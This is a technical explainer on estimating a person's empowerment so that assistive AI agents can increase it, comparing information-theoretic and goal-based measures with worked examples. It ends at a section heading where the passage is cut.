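# Estimating a human's empowerment so that assistive agents can increase it

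## What empowerment is and why an assistant would estimate someone else's

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine the situation it will later be in. It is high for a person in an open square, low for a person in a locked cell, and zero for a person whose actions change nothing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents, so that nobody would have to write a new goal for every task. About a decade later, researchers also began applying it to assistants. An assistant, which may be a robot, a video game character or a piece of software, can estimate the empowerment of the person it is helping and then act to increase it.

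The second use addresses the problem that an assistant usually has to act before it knows what the person wants. It can watch the person and guess, but the person may be unable to correct a wrong guess. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a small case in which a person and a robot take turns building a shape, with two blocks left to place. The person's shape needs both blocks at the side. The only other shape the robot considers needs one at the side and one on top. The robot interprets each move as if the person were building alone. If the person puts a block at the side, the move fits both shapes, so a robot that initially gave the right shape a 30 percent probability raises it only to 46 percent and puts its own block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the wrong shape. The person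 cannot prevent this whenever the robot starts by giving the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix the problem with a robot that interprets moves as deliberate signals, but their guarantee covers only games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

An assistant that raises a person's empowerment does not have to guess their goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for someone who wants to reach C. If the robot wrongly infers that the person wants B, it opens the wrong door. If it tries to increase the person's control instead, it opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for the person, and D shut because D leads to the same place as C. Empowerment here depends on the number of different places the person can reach, so opening another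 door does not always increase it. Du and colleagues later tried the idea with real users.

### A world in which two agents act

A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as where the person stands and which doors are locked. At each step an agent takes an *action*, and a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Agents in these models usually try to collect as much reward as they can over time, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by 0.9^10, or about 0.35. This model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

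With two agents the transition rule takes both actions as inputs. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which later work on assistance adapted, it reads

$$T(s' \mid s, a^{H}, a^{R}),$$

the probability of next state $s'$ given the present state $s$, the human's action $a^{H}$ and the robot's action $a^{R}$. The same step by the person can therefore lead to different places depending on what the assistant does.

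### Information, and the definition of 2005

Empowerment borrows two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the amount of uncertainty in something unknown, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. A fair coin toss carries one bit of it, a certainty none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Take a person at a junction with two open doors, and an observer who wants to predict which room the person will be in a minute from now. If the person is equally likely to choose either door, the observer faces one bit of uncertainty. Tell the observer which door the person chose and the uncertainty disappears, so the action settles one bit about the future. Now lock the right-hand door. A person who tries it finds it locked, turns round and goes left, and so ends up in the left-hand room either way. The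 observer had nothing to be uncertain about, and the action settles zero bits. (An observer who checked after two seconds, and counted "still at the junction" as an outcome, would get a different answer. The choice of outcomes and of the moment to look is part of the measure.)

Chance also lowers empowerment. If both doors are open but a crowd pushes the person through the wrong one a tenth of the time, their empowerment is about 0.53 bits. If this happens half the time, their empowerment is zero, because even though they still visit both rooms, their choice of door has no effect on which one they enter.

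Habit is a separate matter. A person with two working doors and no crowd who goes left nine times out of ten produces mutual information of only 0.47 bits. The building has not changed, only the person's use of it. Empowerment removes the effect of habit by asking for the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve, which at this junction is one bit. Information theorists call that maximum a *channel capacity*. They devised it for telegraph lines and the like, where a sender puts a signal in at one end and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version at the other. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal and its own later sensor reading as the message received. For sequences of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, empowerment is

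$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\, S_{t+n}).$$

The calculation starts from the present state and lists every sequence of $n$ actions, where $n$ is called the *horizon*. For each sequence, it computes the probability of every sensor reading $n$ steps later. It then searches for the probability distribution over sequences that maximizes the mutual information, using an efficient iterative algorithm from information theory.

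When the outcomes of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. An agent on an open grid that can stay put or step in four directions has 25 two-step sequences, which lead to 13 different cells, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits. In a corner, where steps into the wall do nothing, the same sequences lead to 6 cells, or 2.6 bits, so an agent that tries to raise its own empowerment would leave the corner.

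Klyubin and colleagues used examples to argue that empowerment tracks something worth having. Sugar helps a bacterium, social rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, in each case by widening the range of things they can do next. Klyubin and colleagues also note that strategy in the board game Othello improved once players discovered "mobility", the number of available moves. These examples are only suggestive, and whether the argument carries over to assistance is an empirical question. They also measured an agent's influence only at its own sensors. Turning a page with the left or right hand is therefore one outcome for an agent that perceives only the page, but two for an agent that also feels its hands.

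Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of them with a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves. For the same reason, the calculation uses the action probabilities that achieve the maximum only to value a state, not to choose the agent's actions. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate this with a cliff. An agent may value standing near the edge because jumping would lead somewhere new, and the calculation will give the jump some probability. But an agent that chooses its actions by the empowerment of the states they lead to will not jump, because it would have very little empowerment once it was injured at the bottom. If the ground is slippery, it will also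 keep some distance from the edge, since it might fall.

Some later estimators drop the maximum and measure mutual information under the person's actual habits (*effective empowerment*). Others ignore actions and measure only how many states the person can reach (*choice*).

### From an agent's own control to another's

One agent can maximise empowerment calculated from another agent's actions and sensors. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) applies this to video game companions, the computer-controlled allies that accompany a player and often get in the way. The companion picks the action it expects to give the highest weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence over what the player will perceive (0.3), called transfer empowerment.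 The horizon is two turns, and the weights came from trial and error.

In a simple dungeon game, this rule produced a companion that shot enemies who threatened the player and stayed out of the player's path. Without transfer empowerment, the companion would not follow the player down a narrow corridor, where its own options shrank. When enemies threatened both at once, the companion saved itself first if the player stood to lose only some health, and sacrificed itself if the player was about to die. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged this behavior by inspection, in scenarios they had designed themselves, and left studying real players' experience to later work.

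Two of their fixes are more instructive than the successes. At first, the companion protected the player only when its horizon exceeded the player's remaining health points. A wounded character in most games moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so wounds didn't reduce the player's empowerment until the last one killed. They made actions fail more often as health fell, and the companion began to prevent injuries too. The companion also sometimes fled from the player, because it treated every action open to the player as equally likely, including shooting the companion. They fixed this by removing actions likely to destroy the companion from the forecast, which they called trust.

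Salge and Polani, with their colleague Cornelius Glackin, first suggested the idea for robots in 2014, before the game companions, and the two later worked it out in more detail. The novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of 1942 tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Words such as "harm" are hard to turn into a program, so Salge and Polani proposed three measurable quantities instead. The human's empowerment stands in for protection. The human's influence over what the robot perceives stands in for obedience, since it rewards a robot for staying within reach and responding predictably. The robot's own empowerment stands in for self-preservation. In one simulation, a laser bars a human's way but cannot hurt the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, and low when the robot crowds the human. The robot has an incentive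 to block the beam only when the human is close enough to walk through it. Salge and Polani offer these measures as heuristics, not as a complete ethics. They consider the horizon a serious limit, because a robot with a short horizon would count a restriction as a loss even where it prevents greater damage later.

An opponent can also use an estimate of someone's empowerment. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) builds game opponents that choose actions to reduce the player's empowerment.

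Estimating another agent's empowerment is harder than estimating one's own. A robot can learn what its own motors do by running them. To estimate a person's empowerment, as Salge and Polani point out, it must first pick the person out of the scene and then supply a model of what that person can do and perceive. The choice of sensors in this model matters because the assistant will protect only the forms of influence that the modelled person could notice. If the assistant is unsure what a person's action will lead to, it must spread its forecast over several outcomes, which lowers the estimate just as if the person had less control.

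The assistant's own behaviour also complicates the estimate, because it is part of the channel. In the junction example, suppose the assistant has the key to the right-hand door. If it keeps that door open, the person has one bit of empowerment. If it locks and unlocks the door at random, so that half of all attempts to go right end in the left-hand room, empowerment drops to about 0.32 bits. The assistant must therefore forecast its own behaviour to compute the quantity that is supposed to guide that behaviour. The standard calculation handles this badly because it fixes each sequence of actions at the outset and lets nobody respond to events before the horizon, although much of an assistant's value lies in its responses.

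### Goal inference and assistance games

The main alternative is *goal inference*, in which the assistant infers the person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. One common tool, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formulated goal inference as a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Exact solutions require planning over everything the robot might come to believe, which is intractable in general, and for years researchers solved only toy cases. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, have since trained an assistant for house-building in the game Minecraft with more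 than 10^400 possible goals. It cut a simulated person's work from about 200 actions to 158 while the pair finished more of the house, and it also reduced the work of real players. Computational difficulty is therefore a weaker argument for empowerment than it was. The deeper disagreement is about each method's assumptions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games assume a true utility function that the assistant can identify, while human goals change and may not be identifiable. They also criticise channel capacity for ignoring the limits of human rationality and whether the person can attain any particular goal. For example, a person at the junction who wants to enter neither room still has one bit of empowerment.

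## Choosing which measure of a person's control to estimate

Researchers who build assistants have used or proposed at least five measures of a person's control. In simple cases, such as unlocking a door that the person wants to use, all five increase together. They diverge when the person has strong habits, when chance affects the outcome, or when nobody would want the available options. An assistant pursues whichever measure its designers choose, so they need to choose one before working out how to compute it.

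### The five definitions

Let $s$ be the current state, $A$ the person's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ the state at a later time. Every definition takes the assistant's policy as given.

*Empowerment* is the maximum described earlier, $\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) imagine removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains to measure what the agent could do.

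*Effective empowerment* puts the controller back. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, take the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, under the policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ that the person and the assistant actually follow, and add it up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, I(A_t;\,S^{+}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

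Here $S^{+}$ is the state a random number of steps ahead. The look-ahead stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so near futures count for more than distant ones. The sum gives the assistant a reason to act now for the sake of control the person will have later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a slightly different quantity, calculated from "skills" (whole ways of reacting to events) instead of single actions. The paper defines *potential empowerment* as the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from a given state.

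Two further measures leave the person's actions out of the formula. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, define *discrete choice* as the number of states in which the person has any chance of being after $n$ steps, and *entropic choice* as the entropy of that future state:

$$DC = \big|\{s' : P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid s_t,\pi_H)>0\}\big|, \qquad EC = H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t,\pi_H).$$

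A room the person enters once in a thousand visits adds one to the count, as does a room they enter daily, but it adds very little to the entropy. Both measures assume the person follows their own policy, so a room behind a door they never open adds nothing to either. When an assistant is present, Franzmeyer and colleagues condition the entropy on the assistant's actions, because the assistant could otherwise raise the entropy by moving unpredictably.

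The fifth measure, from Heitzig and Potham, begins with a set of possible goals. Each goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The assistant does not try to work out which goal the person holds. For every goal in the set, it estimates how well the person would do if they pursued it:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\notin g \text{ and nothing more can happen},\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

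The expectation uses the assistant's model of what the person would do in pursuit of $g$. The result is the probability of reaching the goal, reduced by a factor $\gamma_h$ for each step the person has to wait. The person's power is then

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain, with no discount for waiting, has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$, which must be greater than 1, favours reliability. With $\zeta=2$, two certain goals add 2 to the sum, while four goals at even odds add only 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Their axioms include the requirements that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that a person's power in two unrelated situations adds up. The discounting has a weaker basis, since they chose it as the simplest form the axioms allow. An earlier version of the measure, in *Model-Based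 Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), was already meant to count the goals that people can reach given their information, their cognitive limits and the behaviour of others. Heitzig and Potham also give a rule for adding up power across people when an assistant affects more than one person.

### One room with four exits

A person stands in a room with four exits, takes one, and stays in whichever room they reach. In an ordinary building, each exit leads to a different room. In a scrambled building, every exit leads to one of those four rooms at random. A wanderer uses all four exits equally often, while a creature of habit takes the same exit 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent.

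| Measure | Wanderer, ordinary building | Creature of habit, ordinary building | Anyone, scrambled building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable states | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy of the future state | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective empowerment (one choice) | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 0 bits |
| Goal attainment | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

The last row assumes four possible goals, one for each room, none of which holds at the start. It also assumes no discount, $\zeta = 2$, and a person who takes the exit most likely to lead to the room they want.

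The count is the same in all three cases. Entropy is as high for a person sent to a room at random as for one who chooses freely. Empowerment distinguishes those two people but doesn't depend on habit. Effective empowerment does, so it gives a person who acts from habit a score close to that of someone with no control.

The score in the scrambled building is negative because the person has a one-in-four chance of reaching any given room, so the sum is $4\times(1/4)^2=1/4$, and its logarithm is −2. Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta=2$ partly because it makes the scores symmetric about zero. With $k$ goals, a person who can reach any goal with certainty scores $+\log_2 k$, and a person who reaches each goal with equal probability whatever they do scores $-\log_2 k$. If all four exits led to the same room, the score would be 0, whereas empowerment is zero both in that case and in the scrambled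 building.

Other conventions would change the figures but not their order. With $\zeta=1$, the scrambled building scores 0. A discount of 0.9 for the single step lowers all three figures by 0.30 bits. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy some goal, which keeps power from going negative. Here that would add a fifth goal, being in the starting room, which the person has already attained, and the three figures would be 2.32, 2.32 and 0.32. The table instead follows *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which drops that requirement and allows calculations without a discount.

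The creature of habit's 2 bits also depend on an assumption about what this person would do if they wanted a different room. If they would still take the usual exit 97 percent of the time, their goal attainment falls to −0.09 bits. So the measure depends on behaviour, but largely on behaviour that the assistant may never have observed.

### When the measures agree

If each action has only one possible outcome, the second term of the mutual information $H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$ is zero, leaving only the entropy of the future state. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that entropic choice therefore equals effective empowerment when transitions are deterministic and the person's own policy is the distribution over actions. The two ordinary-building columns show this equality. It fails in the scrambled building because knowing which exit the person took removes none of the uncertainty about the future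 state.

The equality also requires $A$ to cover the person's whole sequence of actions up to the moment of measurement. Myers and colleagues use only the current action, so the person's later actions count as noise. For example, someone who makes two left-or-right turns at random ends up in one of four places. The entropy of the final position is 2 bits, but the first turn accounts for only 1 bit.

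Empowerment is never lower than the mutual information between the same actions and outcomes under the person's own behaviour. The two are equal only if that behaviour already maximises the mutual information, as the wanderer's does. Myers and colleagues describe mutual information as the distance between the person's average future and the most distant future that an action can produce, which is true only at the maximum. When the creature of habit takes a rare exit, the outcome is 6.6 bits from the average (the logarithm of 1/0.01), but the mutual information is 0.24 bits because it averages over all the person's actions.

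As noted earlier, empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Discrete choice gives that number only if the person sometimes tries every action. If the creature of habit never used the other three exits, discrete choice would drop to 1 while empowerment stayed at 2 bits.

Goal attainment matches empowerment in the ordinary building because every room is a possible goal and the person can always reach it. Heitzig and Potham prove that goal attainment is at least as high as empowerment for one-off choices in which every outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational and $\zeta=1$. At the earlier junction, where a crowd pushes the person through the wrong door a tenth of the time, goal attainment is $\log_2(0.9+0.9)$, or 0.85 bits, and empowerment is 0.53 bits. Goal attainment is no longer guaranteed to be at least as high as empowerment if the person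 makes mistakes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a score that rises with goal attainment in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states, and in each state a person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes with various probabilities. They ranked the states by each measure, and the average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The set-up favoured agreement, since every outcome was something the person might want.

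### What the person could do, or what the person does

The main decision is whether to measure the control available to the person (potential empowerment) or the control their present behaviour uses (effective empowerment). Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment walks down the trails.

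A person's habit of not using an option is a poor reason to treat it as worthless. Suppose an assistant locks one of the creature of habit's three spare exits, and the person uses the usual exit whenever they find the spare one locked. Effective empowerment drops by 0.08 bits and empowerment by 0.42. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore lock the exit in return for a gain of just over 0.08 bits elsewhere, even if the exit was a fire escape. It would also gain nothing by unlocking a door that the person had given up trying, until the person tried it again.

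Worse, obstructing someone can raise their effective empowerment. If the assistant locks the person's favourite exit, and the person sees this and picks one of the other three at random, their effective empowerment rises from 0.24 to 1.58 bits, while their empowerment falls from 2 to 1.58 bits. The example is artificial, but the problem is general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that generating information requires variation, whereas a rational person with a fixed goal tends to do the same thing every time. Someone who always gets what they want by the same route therefore has no effective empowerment.

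The case for using actual behaviour is partly practical. Myers and colleagues note that an assistant has data only on what the person does now, not on what a more capable version of the person might do. They also want the assistant to help a person reach the states that person cares about, rather than every possible state.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a strong example in support of that aim, although they do not present it as an argument for effective empowerment. An assistant can either switch on a panel of seven toggles that affect nothing anyone wants, or clear the way to four goals. The person has three steps. With the panel on, each step offers eight distinguishable moves (flip one toggle, or flip none), which gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment but leaves every goal out of reach. With the way clear, every goal is attainable, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits because there are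 just 13 possible histories (the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reaches any). An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore switches on the panel. It makes the same choice if empowerment counts only final states, as in the 2005 definition, rather than whole histories, since the panel then gives 6 bits and the clear way 2.3. Now suppose the person is equally likely to hold any of the four goals and always heads straight for the one they hold. Effective empowerment over the whole episode is then 0 bits with the panel and 2 bits with the way clear.

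Empowerment is therefore a poor measure when the environment contains many controllable things that nobody cares about, as most real environments do. Effective empowerment instead fails when the observed behaviour is narrower than the person's interests, so it is easier to defend when the data cover many occasions and goals than when they come from one person's settled routine.

### Whether the person can get what they might want

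Like Heitzig and Potham, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that channel capacity ignores whether a person can attain their goals. For that reason it rejects empowerment as an index of lost control, though it accepts that empowerment measures steering and excludes luck.

An example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrates the objection. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails. If the wiring is then swapped so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, a person who carries on as before never gets what they want. The outcome still reveals which goal they were pursuing, so the mutual information between goal and outcome remains 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits. Goal attainment falls from 0.70 bits to minus infinity, because the person can no longer attain either goal.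 A real person would probably notice the swap and adapt, so even this result depends on whether the assistant's model of the person includes learning.

That model also lets Heitzig and Potham allow for *bounded rationality*, people's limited ability to pick the best option. They use a standard formula in which a person facing $k$ options, only one of which serves their goal, picks it with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Power then peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is 19 for $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$. With these values, menus of 4, 19 and 100 options give the person 1.6, 2.4 and 1.5 bits of power, while empowerment keeps rising, from 2 to 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

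Allowing for human error also gives an assistant a reason to check instructions. Suppose a person presses the wrong button a tenth of the time, and each step of delay discounts the result by 1 percent. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended result is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation first, the chance rises to 0.96, and a second confirmation doesn't raise it further. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask.

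The measure's results depend on the set of goals, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer could specify the set badly or that someone could manipulate it. If the set divides "has a hot drink" into ten kinds of drink, hot drinks count ten times. Goals can also overlap. If a machine carries a person to a state that satisfies ten listed goals, and the person has no say in it, they score 3.3 bits even though their empowerment is zero. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding the problem by treating every possible state as a goal. But then every arrangement of the seven useless toggles would also be a goal, and the panel would again look valuable. In that example, the measure improves on empowerment only because somebody decided which outcomes a person might want.

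### What each measure needs

The measures also differ in what the assistant needs to compute them. Empowerment requires predicting the results of actions the person may never take, so the assistant needs a simulator or an equivalent model. Franzmeyer and colleagues give this as their reason for using choice instead, which an assistant can estimate by watching where people go. Effective empowerment requires a record of what the person did in addition to where they went, but an assistant can learn it from experience without a simulator.

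| Measure | Simulator or world model | Observed actions of the person | The person's policy | Set of possible goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, covering every action the person could take | No, but it needs a list of available actions | No | No |
| Effective empowerment | No | Yes | Samples of actual behaviour | No |
| Number of reachable states | No | No, observed states are enough | Only as reflected in the states observed | No |
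| Entropy of the future state | No | No, observed states and the assistant's own actions are enough | Only as reflected in the states observed | No |
| Goal attainment | Yes | Not for the calculation, though they can help to fit the model of the person | Yes, a model of what the person would do for each goal | Yes |

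## Estimating by simulating the person's possible moves

An assistant that has a simulator can estimate a person's empowerment by running the simulator forward many times from the present state, giving the simulated person different moves each time, and counting the different situations they end up in. Du and colleagues built an assistant around this estimate and called the method Assistance via Empowerment (AvE).

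The estimate enters as a bonus in the assistant's reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the person's. The original reward contains terms unrelated to the person's particular goal, such as a penalty for collisions. The weight $c_{\text{emp}} \ge 0$ sets how much the person's estimated empowerment counts relative to the original reward. The assistant learns by trial and error to maximize the combined reward over time, so it may accept a small loss of the person's control now for a larger gain later.

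AvE involves two versions of the person. The one the assistant is helping has a goal and pursues it, more or less competently, but AvE does not model this behaviour. It treats the person's moves as part of how the environment changes after each of the assistant's actions. The other version exists only inside the rollouts and picks actions at random. The assistant therefore needs to know which actions the person can take, but not which ones they prefer. (A later section covers the errors this causes.)

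### Counting end states

To estimate the bonus for one state, the assistant does the following:

1. It sets the simulator to that state.
2. It has the simulated person take $T$ random actions, where $T$ is the horizon, and records the state at the end.
3. It repeats this $N$ times, always from the same starting state.
4. It counts the distinct end states and takes the logarithm.

If the rollouts end in 16 different states, the estimate is 4 bits, however often each state came up.

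*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) introduced this kind of sampling to estimate an agent's own empowerment in a world of blocks. In a deterministic world, empowerment depends only on the number of reachable states, so one visit is enough to count a state. Checking every action sequence would give the exact answer, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent on the open grid described earlier has five actions, so there are 3,125 five-step sequences and nearly 9.8 million ten-step ones. But these lead to only 61 and 221 cells, respectively, so a modest sample can find many of them.

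It will usually miss some. If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then $m$ rollouts find on average

$$|S|-\sum_{s}\big(1-p(s)\big)^m$$

of the $|S|$ reachable states, and the estimate approaches the true value from below. Salge and colleagues tried this on several invented distributions over ten reachable states, all with the same empowerment of 3.3 bits. When the ten states are equally likely, 100 rollouts find practically all of them. When one state has 99.1 percent of the probability and the other nine have 0.1 percent each, 100 rollouts find fewer than two states on average, which puts the average estimate below 1 bit. Even 1,000 rollouts find only about 6.7.

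Random walks are uneven in the same way, because they tend to stay near the start. By the formula above, 1,000 five-step rollouts on the open grid reach about 55 of the 61 cells, giving an estimate of 5.8 bits instead of 5.9. With ten steps, 1,000 rollouts reach only about 105 of the 221 cells, giving 6.7 bits instead of 7.8. Walking ten steps due north is one sequence in 9.8 million, so the sample will almost certainly miss it, even though anyone who wanted to go north could do it.

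Salge and colleagues consider this bias an advantage, because an agent that can reach a state through many sequences can still get there when one route closes. That preference is sensible for an agent looking after itself, but it leads an assistant to undervalue anything the person can reach only through a specific series of actions, such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and walking to the far end of a corridor.

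Randomness in the world causes a different error. A conference reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that the original sampling method applies only to deterministic worlds. In the scrambled building described earlier, the method would estimate that the person has 2 bits of control when they have none, and more rollouts would not correct this.

### From counting to variance

Counting also fails when positions and speeds vary continuously. Almost every rollout ends at a slightly different point, so 1,000 rollouts yield about 1,000 end states, or 10 bits, whether the person can cross a field or only move around inside a cupboard. Rounding the positions helps but introduces other errors. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (2013), an earlier overview by Salge, Glackin and Polani, gives the example of an agent that moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2. If the estimator rounds positions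 to whole numbers, the agent appears to have more empowerment at 1.5 than at 1.0, because steps left and right from 1.5 round to different numbers.

More principled estimators for continuous states already existed, but Du and colleagues judged them too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it. They kept the random rollouts but replaced the count with a variance, which their algorithm computes by flattening the $N$ final states into one list of numbers and taking the variance of that list. This variance replaces $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ in the reward. Du and colleagues describe it as a coarse proxy that assumes the noise is the same in every state and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

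A standard formula shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose the person's actions spread the end point along a line with variance $P$, and chance adds variance $N_0$, both following a bell curve. The end point then carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N_0}\right)$$

bits of information about the person's actions. The rollouts reveal only the total, $P+N_0$. If $N_0$ is the same everywhere, a larger total always means more information, and the variance ranks states correctly. If it differs between states, the ranking can reverse. A state with $P=3$ and $N_0=1$ has a total variance of 4 and gives the person 1 bit. A state with $P=1$ and $N_0=9$ has a total of 10 and gives the person 0.08 bits, but an assistant guided by variance would prefer it. A strong signal limits the damage, because the total then mostly reflects what the person does.

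Du and colleagues support the proxy with a comparison on a pendulum, a standard test for empowerment estimates. Researchers already knew how empowerment varies across the pendulum's states, which are combinations of angle and speed. Du and colleagues plotted the variance over the same states, using a long horizon. Both maps peak where the pendulum stands upright and are comparatively low where it has too little energy to swing over the top. They compared the maps only visually, with no measure of error, and left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work.

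In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, which shares two authors with AvE, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) argue that any plausible estimate of empowerment should drive a system like the pendulum to its upright balance point. They call this the "essential property" and use it to judge estimators. This test is better at exposing bad estimates than at confirming good ones, because an estimate can peak in the right place and still be wrong in every other state. The pendulum is also an easy case for the variance, because it has only two state variables and no state is noisier than another. The pendulum's true empowerment map also depends on the settings. The 2013 overview reports that a stronger motor can create a ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and that the pendulum may then stay there.

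Zhao and colleagues propose a better-founded alternative. They train a neural network on recorded movements to predict each end state as a matrix multiplied by the sequence of actions, with a different matrix for each starting state. The matrix shows how strongly actions can push the end state in each independent direction. The estimator divides a limited amount of effort among those directions and adds up the resulting bits, using the formula above. Unlike the variance, this method compares signal with noise, but it requires training a model first.

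### What the variance gets wrong

Consider a person who ends up somewhere along a line, and suppose the rollouts reach each possible end point equally often.

| End points, in metres | What decides the end point | Variance | Logarithm of the count | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and +5 | The person | 25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 9 | The person | 8.25 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
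| 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 9 | The wind | 8.25 | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 90 | A stronger wind | 825 | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

Two distant options have three times the variance of ten nearby ones, because variance measures how far apart the end points are, not how many there are. One could defend this in some settings, since spots a metre apart may be much the same to the person. The results for wind are harder to defend, because the score rises with the strength of the wind even though the person controls nothing in either case.

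Another of Du and colleagues' reviewers gave a more worrying example, a wheelchair that tries to "empower" its occupant at a busy road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost always gets the occupant to the other side, while crossing elsewhere has more varied outcomes, so the proxy would favour crossing elsewhere. The meta-review recommended acceptance but listed the assumptions about noise among the paper's clear limitations. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the proxy is sensitive to noise that differs between states.

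The variance can also mislead when both assumptions hold. Suppose chance adds a variance of 1 in every direction. In a long corridor, the person's actions add a variance of 9 along its length and nothing across it. In a square room, they add 3 in each direction. The total variance is larger in the corridor, but the person has more control in the room, with 2 bits compared to 1.7 in the corridor.

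Leaving out the logarithm makes the assistant more willing to gamble with the person's control. Suppose the assistant can either secure a state in which the person's actions produce a variance of 40, or take a gamble with equal chances of a variance of 100 and a variance of 0. The gamble has the higher average variance, 50, so an assistant that maximizes variance would choose it. In bits, again with a noise variance of 1, the safe option gives 2.7 and the gamble averages 1.7, because half the time the gamble leaves the person with no control.

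Flattening the list adds a further error. If the person is certain to end at (0, 10), the flattened list contains only zeros and tens, and its variance is 25. If they are certain to end at (5, 5), the variance is 0, even though the person has no control in either case. An assistant that followed the algorithm as printed could earn a bonus by moving the person to a place whose coordinates differ.

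A designer could fix these last three problems by calculating the variance separately for each coordinate, comparing it with the noise and adding up the logarithms. The wind is a harder problem because a list of end points does not record which actions led to them, so no calculation on that list alone can separate the person's influence from chance.

### A simulated person trapped by blocks

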